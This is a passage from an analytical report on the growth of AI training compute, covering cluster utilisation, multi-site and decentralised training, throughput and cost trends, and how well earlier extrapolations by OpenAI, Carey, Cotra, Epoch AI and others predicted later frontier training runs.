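| Megatron-LM, 1 trillion parameters, 2021 | 3,072 A100s | 52% with repeated work | 502 |
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters, 2022 | 6,144 TPU v4s | 46% | 780 |
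| Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | 8,192 H100s | 43% | 3,500 |
| Llama 3.1-405B, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | 41% | 6,600 |
| BaGuaLu-2, 2026 | 12,288 GPUs | about 33% | 2,012 |
| Generalized Tensor Parallelism, 2 trillion parameters, 2026 | 12,288 GPUs | – | 13,030 |

The throughputs for PaLM and Llama are the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed and the utilisation. *Megatron-LM* (2019) reports that a single chip reached 30% of its peak and that 512 chips kept 76% of that efficiency, which gives a utilisation of about 23% for 2019. The 2021 figure of 52% comes from a speed test and includes repeated calculations. It would be about 39% if they were not counted.

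Meta's figures illustrate the batch-size limit. When Meta doubled the number of chips from 8,192 to 16,384, it kept the number of tokens per batch constant, so each copy of the model processed fewer tokens per step. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and training became about 1.9 times as fast. At the higher speed, the 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP needed to train Llama 3.1-405B would take about 66 days without interruptions.

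The number of chips alone is a poor guide to a cluster's speed. *BaGuaLu-2* (2026) and *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026) both describe training on 12,288 GPUs, but the second system was about 6.5 times as fast. Each of its chips sustained 1,060 x 10^12 useful operations per second, more than an H100's theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers. The system kept 98% of its throughput per chip when the number of chips and the batch size both tripled, and 92% when the number of chips doubled but the batch size stayed fixed.

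Newer hardware doesn't guarantee higher utilisation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for pretraining on Nvidia's B300 chips while training ran smoothly. The average was 18% because training was slow for a while after each restart. A speed measured over a few smooth hours therefore overstates what a cluster achieves over a whole run.

The largest clusters are missing from the table because their owners don't publish utilisation. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, GPT-6 Astra's cluster would have sustained about 10^20 FLOP/s, nearly eight times the highest figure in the table.

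### Training across several sites

Companies have begun to spread single training runs over more than one data centre, mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity for a very large cluster in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) lists GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the sites are not public. Google also trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings. In a 2025 test, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters in two data centres 1,000 km apart. Microsoft is building a network of large AI data centres in different regions so that they can train models together.

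Data parallelism suits training across several sites because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. Tensor parallelism, which requires several exchanges per layer, can stay inside each site. The links between sites still have to be very fast. Epoch AI calculated the speed needed for a hypothetical run of 5 x 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times as large as Grok 4's. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, linked in a ring by 4,800 km of optical fibre.

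The model in this example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. With batches of 1.1 billion tokens, it needs about 1.8 million steps, so a 100-day run allows 4.8 seconds per step. Epoch AI wanted communication to lengthen the run by no more than 5%, which leaves about 250 milliseconds to exchange gradients at each step. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. The gradient, at 16 bits per parameter, is about 1.15 x 10^15 bits, and a link carrying 6 x 10^15 bits per second could send it in about 190 milliseconds. The exchange would therefore take about 215 milliseconds in total, which is just within the limit.

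Such a link would carry 30 times as much data as MAREA, a transatlantic cable. But Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies could also use some of the "dark fibre" that already lies unused across the United States.

Cost and speed therefore don't rule out training across distant sites, although the 23-site network exists only as a calculation. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Long links can fail, building in many places requires many permits, and a future training method might need to send more data than the links can carry.

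### Training over the internet

Decentralised training uses computers with separate owners, connected by the ordinary internet. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that at that speed, exchanging gradients for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days per step, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

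DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps. The participants then combine their changes to update the shared model, and all start again from the updated version. With 500 times fewer exchanges, communication time falls from 5,000 years to ten.

Compression reduces this further. Sending each number in 4 bits instead of 32 cuts the data to an eighth, which would bring ten years down to about 15 months. Participants can also send only the largest changes and save the rest for a later exchange. Another version of DiLoCo sends different parts of the model at different times, so computers can keep training while they communicate.

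These savings make training less efficient, because copies of the model that train separately drift apart. Going from one participant to eight worsens the model about as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating roughly from that result, Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

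The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, in this way. Participants trained separately for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging their changes to the model in 8-bit form, so communication took only about 16% of the time. The run used 6 x 10^22 FLOP. DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis Research instead split the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model among participants and compressed the results passed between them up to 100-fold.

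Reinforcement learning is easier to spread over the internet, because many computers can generate a model's attempts at a task without exchanging gradients. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers to help train an existing model with 32 billion parameters. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to perform worse than the model it started from, though decentralised training may not have been the cause. Prime Intellect trained its successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised cluster.

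Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the largest decentralised runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and December 2025, or about 20x per year. They started from almost nothing, and were still about 1,000 times smaller than Grok 4's run. If decentralised runs kept growing 20x per year and frontier runs 5x, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year:

*years to catch up = log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5*

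That would put the crossover around the end of 2030. Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would match a gap of about 2,000. If frontier runs instead grew at the slower pace of the known record since Grok 4, the gap would close in about three years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect decentralised runs to catch up this decade, because their organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, sustained about 9 x 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly 1/300 of what a frontier data centre could sustain. Folding@home, the largest volunteer project for simulating proteins, peaked at 2.4 x 10^18 FLOP/s. At that speed, a 100-day run would total about 2 x 10^25 FLOP, the scale of GPT-4. Networks can grow larger when participants earn money, as Bitcoin's has. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a site that could train a model with 3 x 10^27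 FLOP.

From these comparisons, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold, and that they could keep growing at their current rate for three to six years. That period looks too long, because at 20x per year even 5,000-fold growth would take less than three years. Frontier runs, growing 5x per year, would become almost 100 times larger in the same period, so the largest decentralised run would be about a twentieth the size of the largest frontier run.

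In December 2025, Covenant AI was using Templar for another large decentralised run, training a model with 72 billion parameters. If Templar kept up its speed for 100 days, it would perform about 8 x 10^24 FLOP. That would be about 13 times as much as the largest previous decentralised run, but less than a hundredth of the compute reported for GPT-6 Astra.

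## How fast has cluster throughput grown, and what else raised the total?

Since about 2018, the throughput of the clusters that train the largest models has doubled roughly every nine to ten months, while the total compute of the training runs has doubled about every six. Longer runs account for most of the difference. Estimates of how much run length has grown vary widely, and if the lower ones are right, throughput has doubled about every seven months.

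### Chip speed, chip numbers and duration

To distinguish the causes of growth, Epoch AI fitted separate trend lines to the chip speed, number of chips, and length of the training run for frontier models released since 2018.

| Quantity | Annual growth | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x |
| Duration of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x |
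| Product of the three, where Epoch AI has all of them | 4.27x | 3.58x–4.93x |
| Total training compute | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x |

The ranges come from 500 bootstrap samples and cover the middle 80% of results, so they are narrower than 90% intervals would be.

Faster chips (1.41x per year) and more of them (1.69x per year) together raised cluster speed about 2.4x per year, doubling it every 9.6 months. Total training compute grew 4.17x per year, doubling every 5.8 months.

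Calculating how much each factor contributed takes logarithms, because growth factors multiply. The yearly increases of 41%, 69% and 53% add up to 163%, but together the three factors raise compute by 265%. Logarithms of growth factors do add up, so each factor's share is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three:

| Factor | Annual growth | Natural logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
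| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Duration | 1.53x | 0.425 | 33% |
| All three | 3.65x | 1.294 | 100% |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. More chips and faster chips together account for about two-thirds of the growth, and longer runs for the other third.

The three rates multiply to 3.65x per year, which is less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI measured for total compute. The figures differ because a developer may disclose the number of chips but not the training time, or the reverse, so each trend line is based on a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27x per year, which is not statistically significantly different from 4.17x.

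Utilisation may have added a little. Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models, which suggest growth of 1.1x per year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. That would account for about 7% of the growth in compute and shorten the doubling time for throughput to 8.6 months. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its main result because the sample was small and the trend slight. The documented runs in the previous section also give little reason to expect a continuing rise, since none after 2022 exceeded PaLM's 46%.

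The results change fairly little when the sample changes. Using the five largest models at each release instead of the ten largest raises the share of growth due to the number of chips from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x per year. If the number of chips still grew 1.69x per year, cluster speed would then double every eight months or slightly longer.

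### Measuring the clusters directly

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) studied the machines instead of the models, using company announcements, lists of supercomputers and thousands of automated web searches to compile a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025. A system qualified if it was on one campus, had chips suited to training large models, and was at least 1% as fast as the leading system at the time. The growth rates come from the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating.

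The table gives those rates, along with figures for the leading systems at the start and end of the period. Summit is a US government supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and Colossus belongs to xAI.

| | Summit, January 2019 | Colossus, March 2025 | Annual growth in the top ten (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit FLOP/s | 3.5 x 10^18 | 2.0 x 10^20 | 2.5x (2.4x–2.7x) |
| Number of chips | 27,648 | 200,000 | 1.6x (1.5x–1.8x) |
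| Power | 13 MW | 300 MW | 2.0x (1.6x–2.2x) |
| Hardware cost in 2025 dollars | $200 million | $7 billion | 1.9x (1.8x–2.1x) |

Growth of 2.5x per year means doubling every nine months, close to the 9.6 months from the decomposition. The causes contributed in different proportions, however, as speed per chip and the number of chips each grew 1.6x per year here. Pilz and colleagues note that 16-bit speed improved by only 1.38x per year across all AI chips, and suggest that the leading systems did better because their owners bought the best chips available.

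Electrical power grew more slowly than speed because the systems' energy efficiency improved by 1.34x per year, almost entirely through newer chips. Hardware cost also grew more slowly than speed, so each year a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before.

Record speed rose less evenly than the fitted rate suggests. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, a growth rate of only 1.9x per year. Summit was far ahead of most systems of its time, and its owners used it mainly for science rather than for training large models. As late as June 2024, the fastest system in the dataset was a Meta cluster only seven times as fast as Summit. Colossus then raised the record another eightfold within nine months. The speed of company-owned systems, which now do most of the large training runs, grew 2.7x per year, compared with 1.9x for systems owned by governments and universities.

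The dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems used for the 25 largest training runs. It includes about half of Meta's capacity and none of Apple's. The speeds are theoretical peaks, so the growth rate matches growth in actual throughput only if utilisation stayed about the same.

### Disagreement over duration

Pilz and colleagues also estimated the cluster speed that each of the largest training runs needed. They divided each run's total compute by its duration and assumed 40% utilisation. The required speed grew 3.4x per year, doubling every 6.8 months. This is much faster than the 2.4x per year in Epoch AI's decomposition, although both analyses use the same database of models.

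Much of the gap seems to come from the duration of training runs. Where a developer had not disclosed the length of a run, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from a trend line, and they put the growth in duration at 1.4x per year. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used a lower figure of 1.2x per year. Epoch AI has put the increase in run length at fourfold, apparently over ten years, which is only about 1.15x per year. At 1.53x per year, runs would have become four times as long in just over three years.

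Dividing the growth in total compute, 4.17x per year, by each of these rates shows how much the choice matters:

| Growth in duration | Implied growth in throughput | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.53x per year | 2.7x per year | 8.3 months |
| 1.4x per year | 3.0x per year | 7.6 months |
| 1.2x per year | 3.5x per year | 6.7 months |
| 1.15x per year | 3.6x per year | 6.5 months |

The lower rates partly describe earlier years, when runs may have lengthened more slowly, so they don't refute 1.53x since 2018. But they show that the nine-to-ten-month doubling time is less certain than its narrow interval suggests. Even the doubling time in the first row is 8.3 months instead of 9.6, because dividing total compute by duration avoids the missing data on chips.

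Between 2019 and 2025, the fastest company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the speed that the largest reported training runs required. Pilz and colleagues compared the two using each chip's fastest number format, including 8-bit. On that measure, the speed of the company systems grew 3.0x per year, which is not statistically different from the 3.4x growth in the speed that training runs required. Even if the difference were real and lasted, training runs would take about 18 years to use up a tenfold margin.

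### The largest single site

In June 2026, Epoch AI reported that the record for computing capacity at a single data-centre site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown by 3.3x per year. The record rose from the equivalent of 80,000 H100 chips at a Google site to 760,000 at a Meta site in May 2026. For most sites, Epoch AI estimated the power supply from satellite images, permits and company statements, then calculated how much computing the owner's usual chips could do with that power.

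Seven months is shorter than the nine-month doubling time that Pilz and colleagues found, but this is weak evidence that growth has accelerated. The newer trend is based on ten record-setting observations over less than two years. When Epoch AI added random errors to the data and repeated the fit 1,000 times, the middle 90% of results ran from 2.3x to 5.1x per year, which includes the 2.5x equivalent to doubling every nine months. The two studies also measure different things, since the newer one uses 8-bit speeds and counts everything at a site.

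The record kept rising after that analysis. By November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's data lists the owner as SpaceXAI, the new name of xAI. Power has grown more slowly than computing capacity here too. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a doubling time of ten months for the largest site's power capacity since mid-2024. The two trends imply that the record sites' computing capacity per watt grew about 1.4x per year.

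A site's capacity is a peak speed, and the owner may divide the chips between several models or use many of them to serve customers, so capacity does not measure the throughput of a training run. Epoch AI warns that a data centre might not work as one training cluster even if all its servers share a network, and that a cluster can span several campuses.

A model's training cluster can be much smaller than the largest site at the time of its release. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra in Texas on chips equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's data, the company's site in Abilene had exactly that capacity in early 2026 and twice as much by late May. Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July, so Astra's training cluster was probably less than a quarter of the size of the largest site when OpenAI released the model in September.

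### A rough estimate back to 2009

There seems to be no published doubling time for the throughput of distributed training since 2009. The well-known figures describe total operations, not speed. They include 3.43 months from OpenAI, as quoted by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, and four to nine months from Sevilla and colleagues.

Cluster throughput cannot have doubled every 3.43 months since 2012. AlexNet's two graphics cards, running at a third of their peak speed, sustained about 10^12 FLOP/s that year. At that doubling time, a single cluster would have reached about 10^26 FLOP/s by the end of 2025. That is more than 2,000 times the combined peak speed of all the AI chips sold by then, which Epoch AI puts at 20.2 million H100-equivalents.

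A more realistic figure can start from the same two cards. For the other end, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could sustain about 3 x 10^20 FLOP/s in late 2025, assuming 30% utilisation and 8-bit numbers. That is about 290 million times as fast as AlexNet's cards, or 28 doublings in 157 months:

*157 months / 28.1 doublings ≈ 5.6 months per doubling*

This estimate is too fast as a measure of training throughput. It compares an actual training run with a site that may never devote all its chips to one model. It also compares 32-bit operations with 8-bit ones. (Epoch AI's later estimate of the site's capacity would lower its throughput to about 2.2 x 10^20 FLOP/s, but this hardly changes the result.)

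Comparing training runs with each other avoids the first problem. Under the assumptions of the previous section, GPT-6 Astra's cluster would have sustained about 10^20 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. GPT-3 is an intermediate point. Its training took two weeks, according to Epoch AI, so its 3.1 x 10^23 operations required about 2.6 x 10^17 FLOP/s.

| From | To | Increase in throughput | Doubling time |
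|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, September 2012 | Fairwater Atlanta, October 2025 | 290 million-fold | 5.6 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 96 million-fold | 6.3 months |
| AlexNet, September 2012 | GPT-3, May 2020 | 250,000-fold | 5.1 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 390-fold | 8.8 months |

Throughput grew much faster before 2020 than after, which fits the spare-hardware explanation for the slowdown around 2018. The doubling time in the last row is close to the nine months for AI supercomputers. It falls to 7.9 months if OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra with 8-bit numbers, because the cluster would then have been twice as fast.

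From the same numbers, total compute doubled about 11.6 times between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra. Throughput accounts for 8.6 of those doublings, and the other three come from a longer run, about 110 days instead of 14. Duration therefore contributed about a quarter of the doublings, or a sixth in the 8-bit case, compared with a third in Epoch AI's decomposition. These shares depend on one pair of models and an assumed utilisation for the second, so they can't settle the disagreement.

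Average growth is slower when measured from 2009. Assuming roughly six operations per parameter per example, Raina and colleagues' single card sustained about 1.6 x 10^11 FLOP/s in their 29-minute run. This estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, because their training method differed from today's. More than three years later, AlexNet's cards were less than seven times as fast. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) similarly reports that GPUs at first sped up deep learning by 5 to 15 times, and by 2012 by more than 35 times. From Raina and colleagues' card to GPT-6 Astra, throughput doubled about every seven months. A threefold error in the 2009 estimate would change that doubling time by less than half a month.

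### Why costs grew more slowly than compute

The cost of a training run depends on the price of the hardware and on how long the run uses it. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4x per year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. Their sample was 41 models released by the end of 2023.

The estimated cost of training each model is the value its hardware lost during training plus the cost of electricity. It excludes the rest of the hardware's purchase price because a company can use the chips again. The estimate assumes that better chips coming onto the market make old ones lose about 28% of their value per year. For GPT-4, the result was $40 million, although the hardware had cost about $800 million to buy. On average, chips made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, and the network connecting the servers 17%.

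The growth rate does not depend much on this method. Using cloud rental prices roughly doubled the estimated costs, but they grew at almost the same rate, 2.5x per year. Using the purchase price of the hardware also gave 2.5x. Leaving out Google's TPUs raised the rate more, to 3.0x. Google doesn't sell these chips, so the researchers had to estimate what they cost to produce.

Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of AI supercomputers grew 1.9x per year, slower than the 2.4x for training costs. They attribute the difference partly to longer runs, which use up more of the hardware's value, and partly to staff costs. Staff costs can't explain it, because the 2.4x figure covers only hardware and energy. Longer runs are enough to explain it, since 1.9x multiplied by their 1.4x annual growth in run length is about 2.7x.

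Epoch AI's current dashboard lists training costs as rising 3.5x per year but gives no method or period, and another Epoch AI page still gives 2.4x. The higher figure most likely starts later and focuses on language models, because it appears next to the growth in compute for frontier language models since 2020.

Epoch AI's estimates for individual models partly support this. In 2023 dollars, they put the cost of Google's translation system in 2016 at $200,000, GPT-3 in 2020 at $2 million, GPT-4 in 2023 at $40 million, and Grok 4 in 2025 at $500 million. Costs grew 2.4x per year from the translation system to Grok 4, the same rate as in the study, and 2.9x per year from GPT-3 to Grok 4.

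The remaining gap may come from the compute trend itself. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has improved by 1.49x per year since 2023. If compute grows 5x per year and each dollar buys 1.49x more of it each year, costs grow by 5/1.49, or about 3.4x per year. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute per dollar improved at a similar rate, 1.44x per year, but compute grew only 4.2x per year, so the costs of those two models imply growth closer to 3x per year.

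## How well did earlier extrapolations predict what followed?

In its 2018 analysis, OpenAI thought it "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue" in the short term. It said training compute could keep doubling every 3.4 months for several more years if companies had enough reason to pay. The hardware for the largest runs then cost single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Many startups were designing AI chips, and researchers could in principle combine several new ways of using more chips at once. OpenAI added that cost and physics would eventually stop the trend.

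A month later, Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, made a firmer prediction. "We expect this trend to continue," he told the US Congress in written evidence, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, adding that existing technology allowed substantial increases every year for at least five years. Compute kept rising, but far more slowly than the trend. Doubling every 3.5 months, the rate Brockman used, would have increased it about 140,000-fold in five years. The record for training compute rose about 130-fold in almost five and a half years, from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017 to GPT-4 in March 2023.

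### Extending the 3.4-month line

AlexNet took about 4.7 x 10^17 FLOP in September 2012. GPT-3 appeared 92 months later, which leaves time for 27 doublings:

*4.7 x 10^17 x 2^(92/3.4) ≈ 6.6 x 10^25 FLOP*

Training GPT-3 took 3.1 x 10^23 FLOP, so the extrapolated line is about 200 times too high. By September 2026, after 49 doublings, the line reaches about 3 x 10^32 FLOP, some 300,000 times the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025, working together at 40% utilisation, would need more than a thousand years for a run of that size. The line passed GPT-3's level in March 2018, about two years too early, and Astra's in mid-2021, about five years too early.

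Over such a long period, a small change in the assumed doubling time makes a large difference. AI Impacts quotes a figure of 3.5 months from OpenAI's original post, and using it instead of 3.4 months lowers the result for 2026 by a factor of almost three.

The starting point matters more. A line that starts at AlexNet has the same slope as a line fitted to all of OpenAI's data, but it is higher. Lohn and Musser (2022) put the fitted line at 20,000 petaflop/s-days on the day OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3,600, so by their figure the line was only 5.5 times too high. In 2012, the fitted line is almost 40 times below AlexNet, which used an unusually large amount of compute for its time. Even with the lower starting point, the error keeps growing, and by September 2026 the fitted line is about 8,000 times too high.

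Lohn and Musser wrote that the 3.4-month doubling time had continued more or less uninterrupted up to GPT-3, but the 600,000-fold increase they give from AlexNet to GPT-3 works out to a doubling every 4.8 months.

Lyzhov had already declared OpenAI's trend over in April 2021. The compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once in the three years since 2018, compared with about ten times in the three years before. Staying on the trend would have required a run with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, costing $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion.

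This verdict depended on a disputed estimate of the compute used to train DeepMind's AlphaStar. Lyzhov's figure was 2.0 x 10^23 FLOP. In the comments on Lyzhov's post, one reader cited an earlier calculation of 2.4 x 10^24, which would have put AlphaStar roughly on the trend. Another reader lowered Lyzhov's figure to 6 x 10^22 because Lyzhov had confused chips with circuit boards. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40, which is enough to change whether the trend appeared to be continuing in 2019.

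### How long could anyone pay?

Some critics saw at once that the trend would become unaffordable, and Ryan Carey calculated when in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018), a guest post for AI Impacts. The compute used in the largest training run was growing tenfold in just under a year, while the price of compute fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

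Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, including trial runs, and set two ceilings. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on all their research and development, so a company could follow the trend for at most 3.5 to 4.5 years, until 2022 or early 2023. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, as it had at the height of the Manhattan Project. That would last five to six years. Specialised chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper could add three or four more, for a maximum of about ten. (Carey's formula inverts one of the growth rates, which makes the company and government limits three to six months too late.)

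These were upper limits, and Carey said that the trend might stop sooner, which it did. On Carey's projection, the largest run would have reached 1.1 x 10^27 FLOP in spring 2022, about the level reported for GPT-6 Astra more than four years later. The cost of a run would have passed $500 million in 2020, but Epoch AI's first estimate that high is for Grok 4 in July 2025. Carey's assumption about prices was more accurate. If prices fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years, a dollar buys 1.2 to 1.8 times as much compute each year, and between GPT-3 and Grok 4 it bought about 1.4 times as much each year.

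But the spending ceiling can't explain why the trend ended, because growth slowed while the largest runs still cost a few million dollars, thousands of times less than Carey thought a company could afford. The ceiling also now looks too low. Brockman testified that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017 (Quartz, 2026). That covers all the company's computing, not one training run, but it is two and a half times what Carey thought the richest companies could spend on a single experiment.

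Lohn and Musser repeated the exercise with cloud prices. Renting Google's chips cost about $450 per petaflop/s-day, so they could convert the compute at any point on the fitted line into dollars.

| Date | Cost of the largest run on the line | Largest known run at the time | Epoch AI's estimate of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | $9.4 million | GPT-3 | $2 million |
| May 2023 | $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson | GPT-4 | $40 million |
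| June 2026 | more than US GDP | Grok 4 | $500 million |

Cheaper computing would have only slightly delayed the date when the line crossed US GDP, from June 2026 to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years, or to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The supply of chips set a similar limit. By December 2025, a single model on the line would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years, and a supply ten times as large would have postponed this by only a year.

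Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest and might already have done so. The trend had already broken by the time they wrote.

Their more specific estimates had mixed results. They calculated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 3.9 x 10^25 FLOP, but gave no release date for it. Epoch AI estimates that the real GPT-4 used 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, a little over half as much. The original estimate of chip time was closer, at 7,600 GPUs for a year, or 2.8 million chip-days. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI used around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days, or about 2.4 million chip-days.

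They were too pessimistic about spreading a training run across more chips. They called communication between chips arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and reported that some experts doubted whether developers could split models like GPT-3 across many more chips than they were already using. The largest system they described used 4,480 GPUs. According to PC Gamer, Brockman said GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs.

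### Garfinkel's case for longer timelines

Ben Garfinkel argued that the data in OpenAI's chart could mean very capable AI would arrive later than expected, whereas many readers had taken the chart as a sign that it would arrive sooner. He made this argument in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for AI Impacts revised in February 2019.

If people discover that compute has been growing faster than they believed, the AI systems they have seen don't become any better, so each increase in compute must have produced less progress than they thought. The faster growth is also harder to sustain. If compute is a main driver of progress, they should then expect progress to slow soon and then be disappointing. Garfinkel regarded this as the default interpretation, because people in other fields usually treat fast-rising research costs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that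 their spending has grown exponentially while the rate of new discoveries has stayed the same.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to argue that AI becomes highly capable once it passes some threshold of compute, such as the amount a human brain uses. Faster growth would then mean reaching the threshold sooner, whatever the returns to compute had been before then. Garfinkel thought it very hard to make every step of that argument convincing.

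Garfinkel was right that the growth was unsustainable, but the prediction about progress failed. Forecasts for human-level AI moved earlier after compute growth slowed. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, while the leading forecast of 2020 had centred on the 2050s.

The argument's logic may still be sound, because OpenAI's chart overstated the growth in compute behind AI progress. If compute was growing 4x to 5x per year over the long run, rather than 11.5x, then each increase in compute had produced more progress than the chart implied. Better algorithms also contributed much more than forecasters expected.

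### Forecasts that assumed slower growth

The leading forecast of 2020 was Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors. Cotra estimated how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, using comparisons such as the computation in a human brain, and then estimated when a developer could afford that much. To estimate the date, Cotra made assumptions about spending on the largest run, the price of compute, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result.

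Astral Codex Ten scores these assumptions, and those in Tom Davidson's 2023 update, using John Crox's comparison with Epoch AI's data. Both forecasters came close on spending and prices. They did not account for training runs getting longer, and they badly underestimated how much algorithms would improve.

| Growth per year | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8x | 3.6x |
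| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3x | 3.0x |
| Both together | 3.6x | 10.7x |

The forecast of 2.8x per year comes from dividing the combined forecast by the forecast for algorithms. The observed annual growth factor was about 1.3 times as large, and that gap is within the range of estimates for how much longer training runs have become each year. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 2.8x per year gives 2 x 10^26 FLOP in September 2026, a fifth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's trend, by contrast, was too high by a factor of thousands.

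The error on algorithms mattered much more. Over six years, growth of 1.3x per year multiplies efficiency about fivefold, while growth of 3.0x per year multiplies it about 730-fold. Cotra relied mainly on one study, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, and then assumed somewhat slower progress on harder problems. Later research found that algorithms improve faster on harder problems.

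In a 2022 projection for Epoch AI, Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla assumed that training compute would keep doubling about every six months for a while and then return to the older rate of doubling about every 20 months. To estimate when growth would slow, they repeated Carey's calculation with the slower growth rate from their own data. They gave a 75% weight to a slowdown after about 8 years, 20% to one after about 12 years and 5% to one after about 18 years.

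The change was gradual. In each of 10,000 simulations, the growth rate was a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast one was

*w = exp(−t² / 2T²)*

where *t* is the number of years since 2022 and *T* is the number of years from 2022 to the change. The weight starts at 1 and has fallen to about 0.6 when *t* equals *T*.

For 2025, the central projection for the largest run was 8 x 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 x 10^25 to 1.4 x 10^26. The largest known run at the start of that year, Gemini 1.0 Ultra's, was within the range at 5 x 10^25 FLOP. But seven weeks later xAI released Grok-3, which used more than three times the upper end. For 2030, the central projection was 5 x 10^28 FLOP. Interpolating between the two central projections gives about 7 x 10^26 FLOP for September 2026, compared with nearly 10^27 for GPT-6 Astra.

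That is the closest of these early forecasts, although Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla called their figures "projections, not predictions" and doubted that they would be especially accurate. They had the advantage of starting four years later than OpenAI, with data that already included the slower growth after AlphaGo Zero. The outcome is only a weak test of their assumption that growth would return to a slower rate, because they put most of the weight on dates around 2030 or later.

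### A back-test from GPT-3

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI tested whether a forecasting rule would have predicted the computing power used to train GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It started from GPT-3's 3 x 10^23 FLOP and projected growth of 4x and 5x per year up to each model's release date. Its estimate of the compute each model actually used fell between the two projections.

The table extends the same lines to the later record runs. It also shows the range projected from the growth rates for notable and frontier models in data up to June 2020, which were 3.2x and 6.9x per year.

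| Model | At 4x per year | At 5x per year | At 3.2x to 6.9x per year | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 x 10^25 | 3 x 10^25 | 8 x 10^24 to 7 x 10^25 | 2 x 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 | 4 x 10^25 | 8 x 10^25 | 2 x 10^25 to 3 x 10^26 | 5 x 10^25 |
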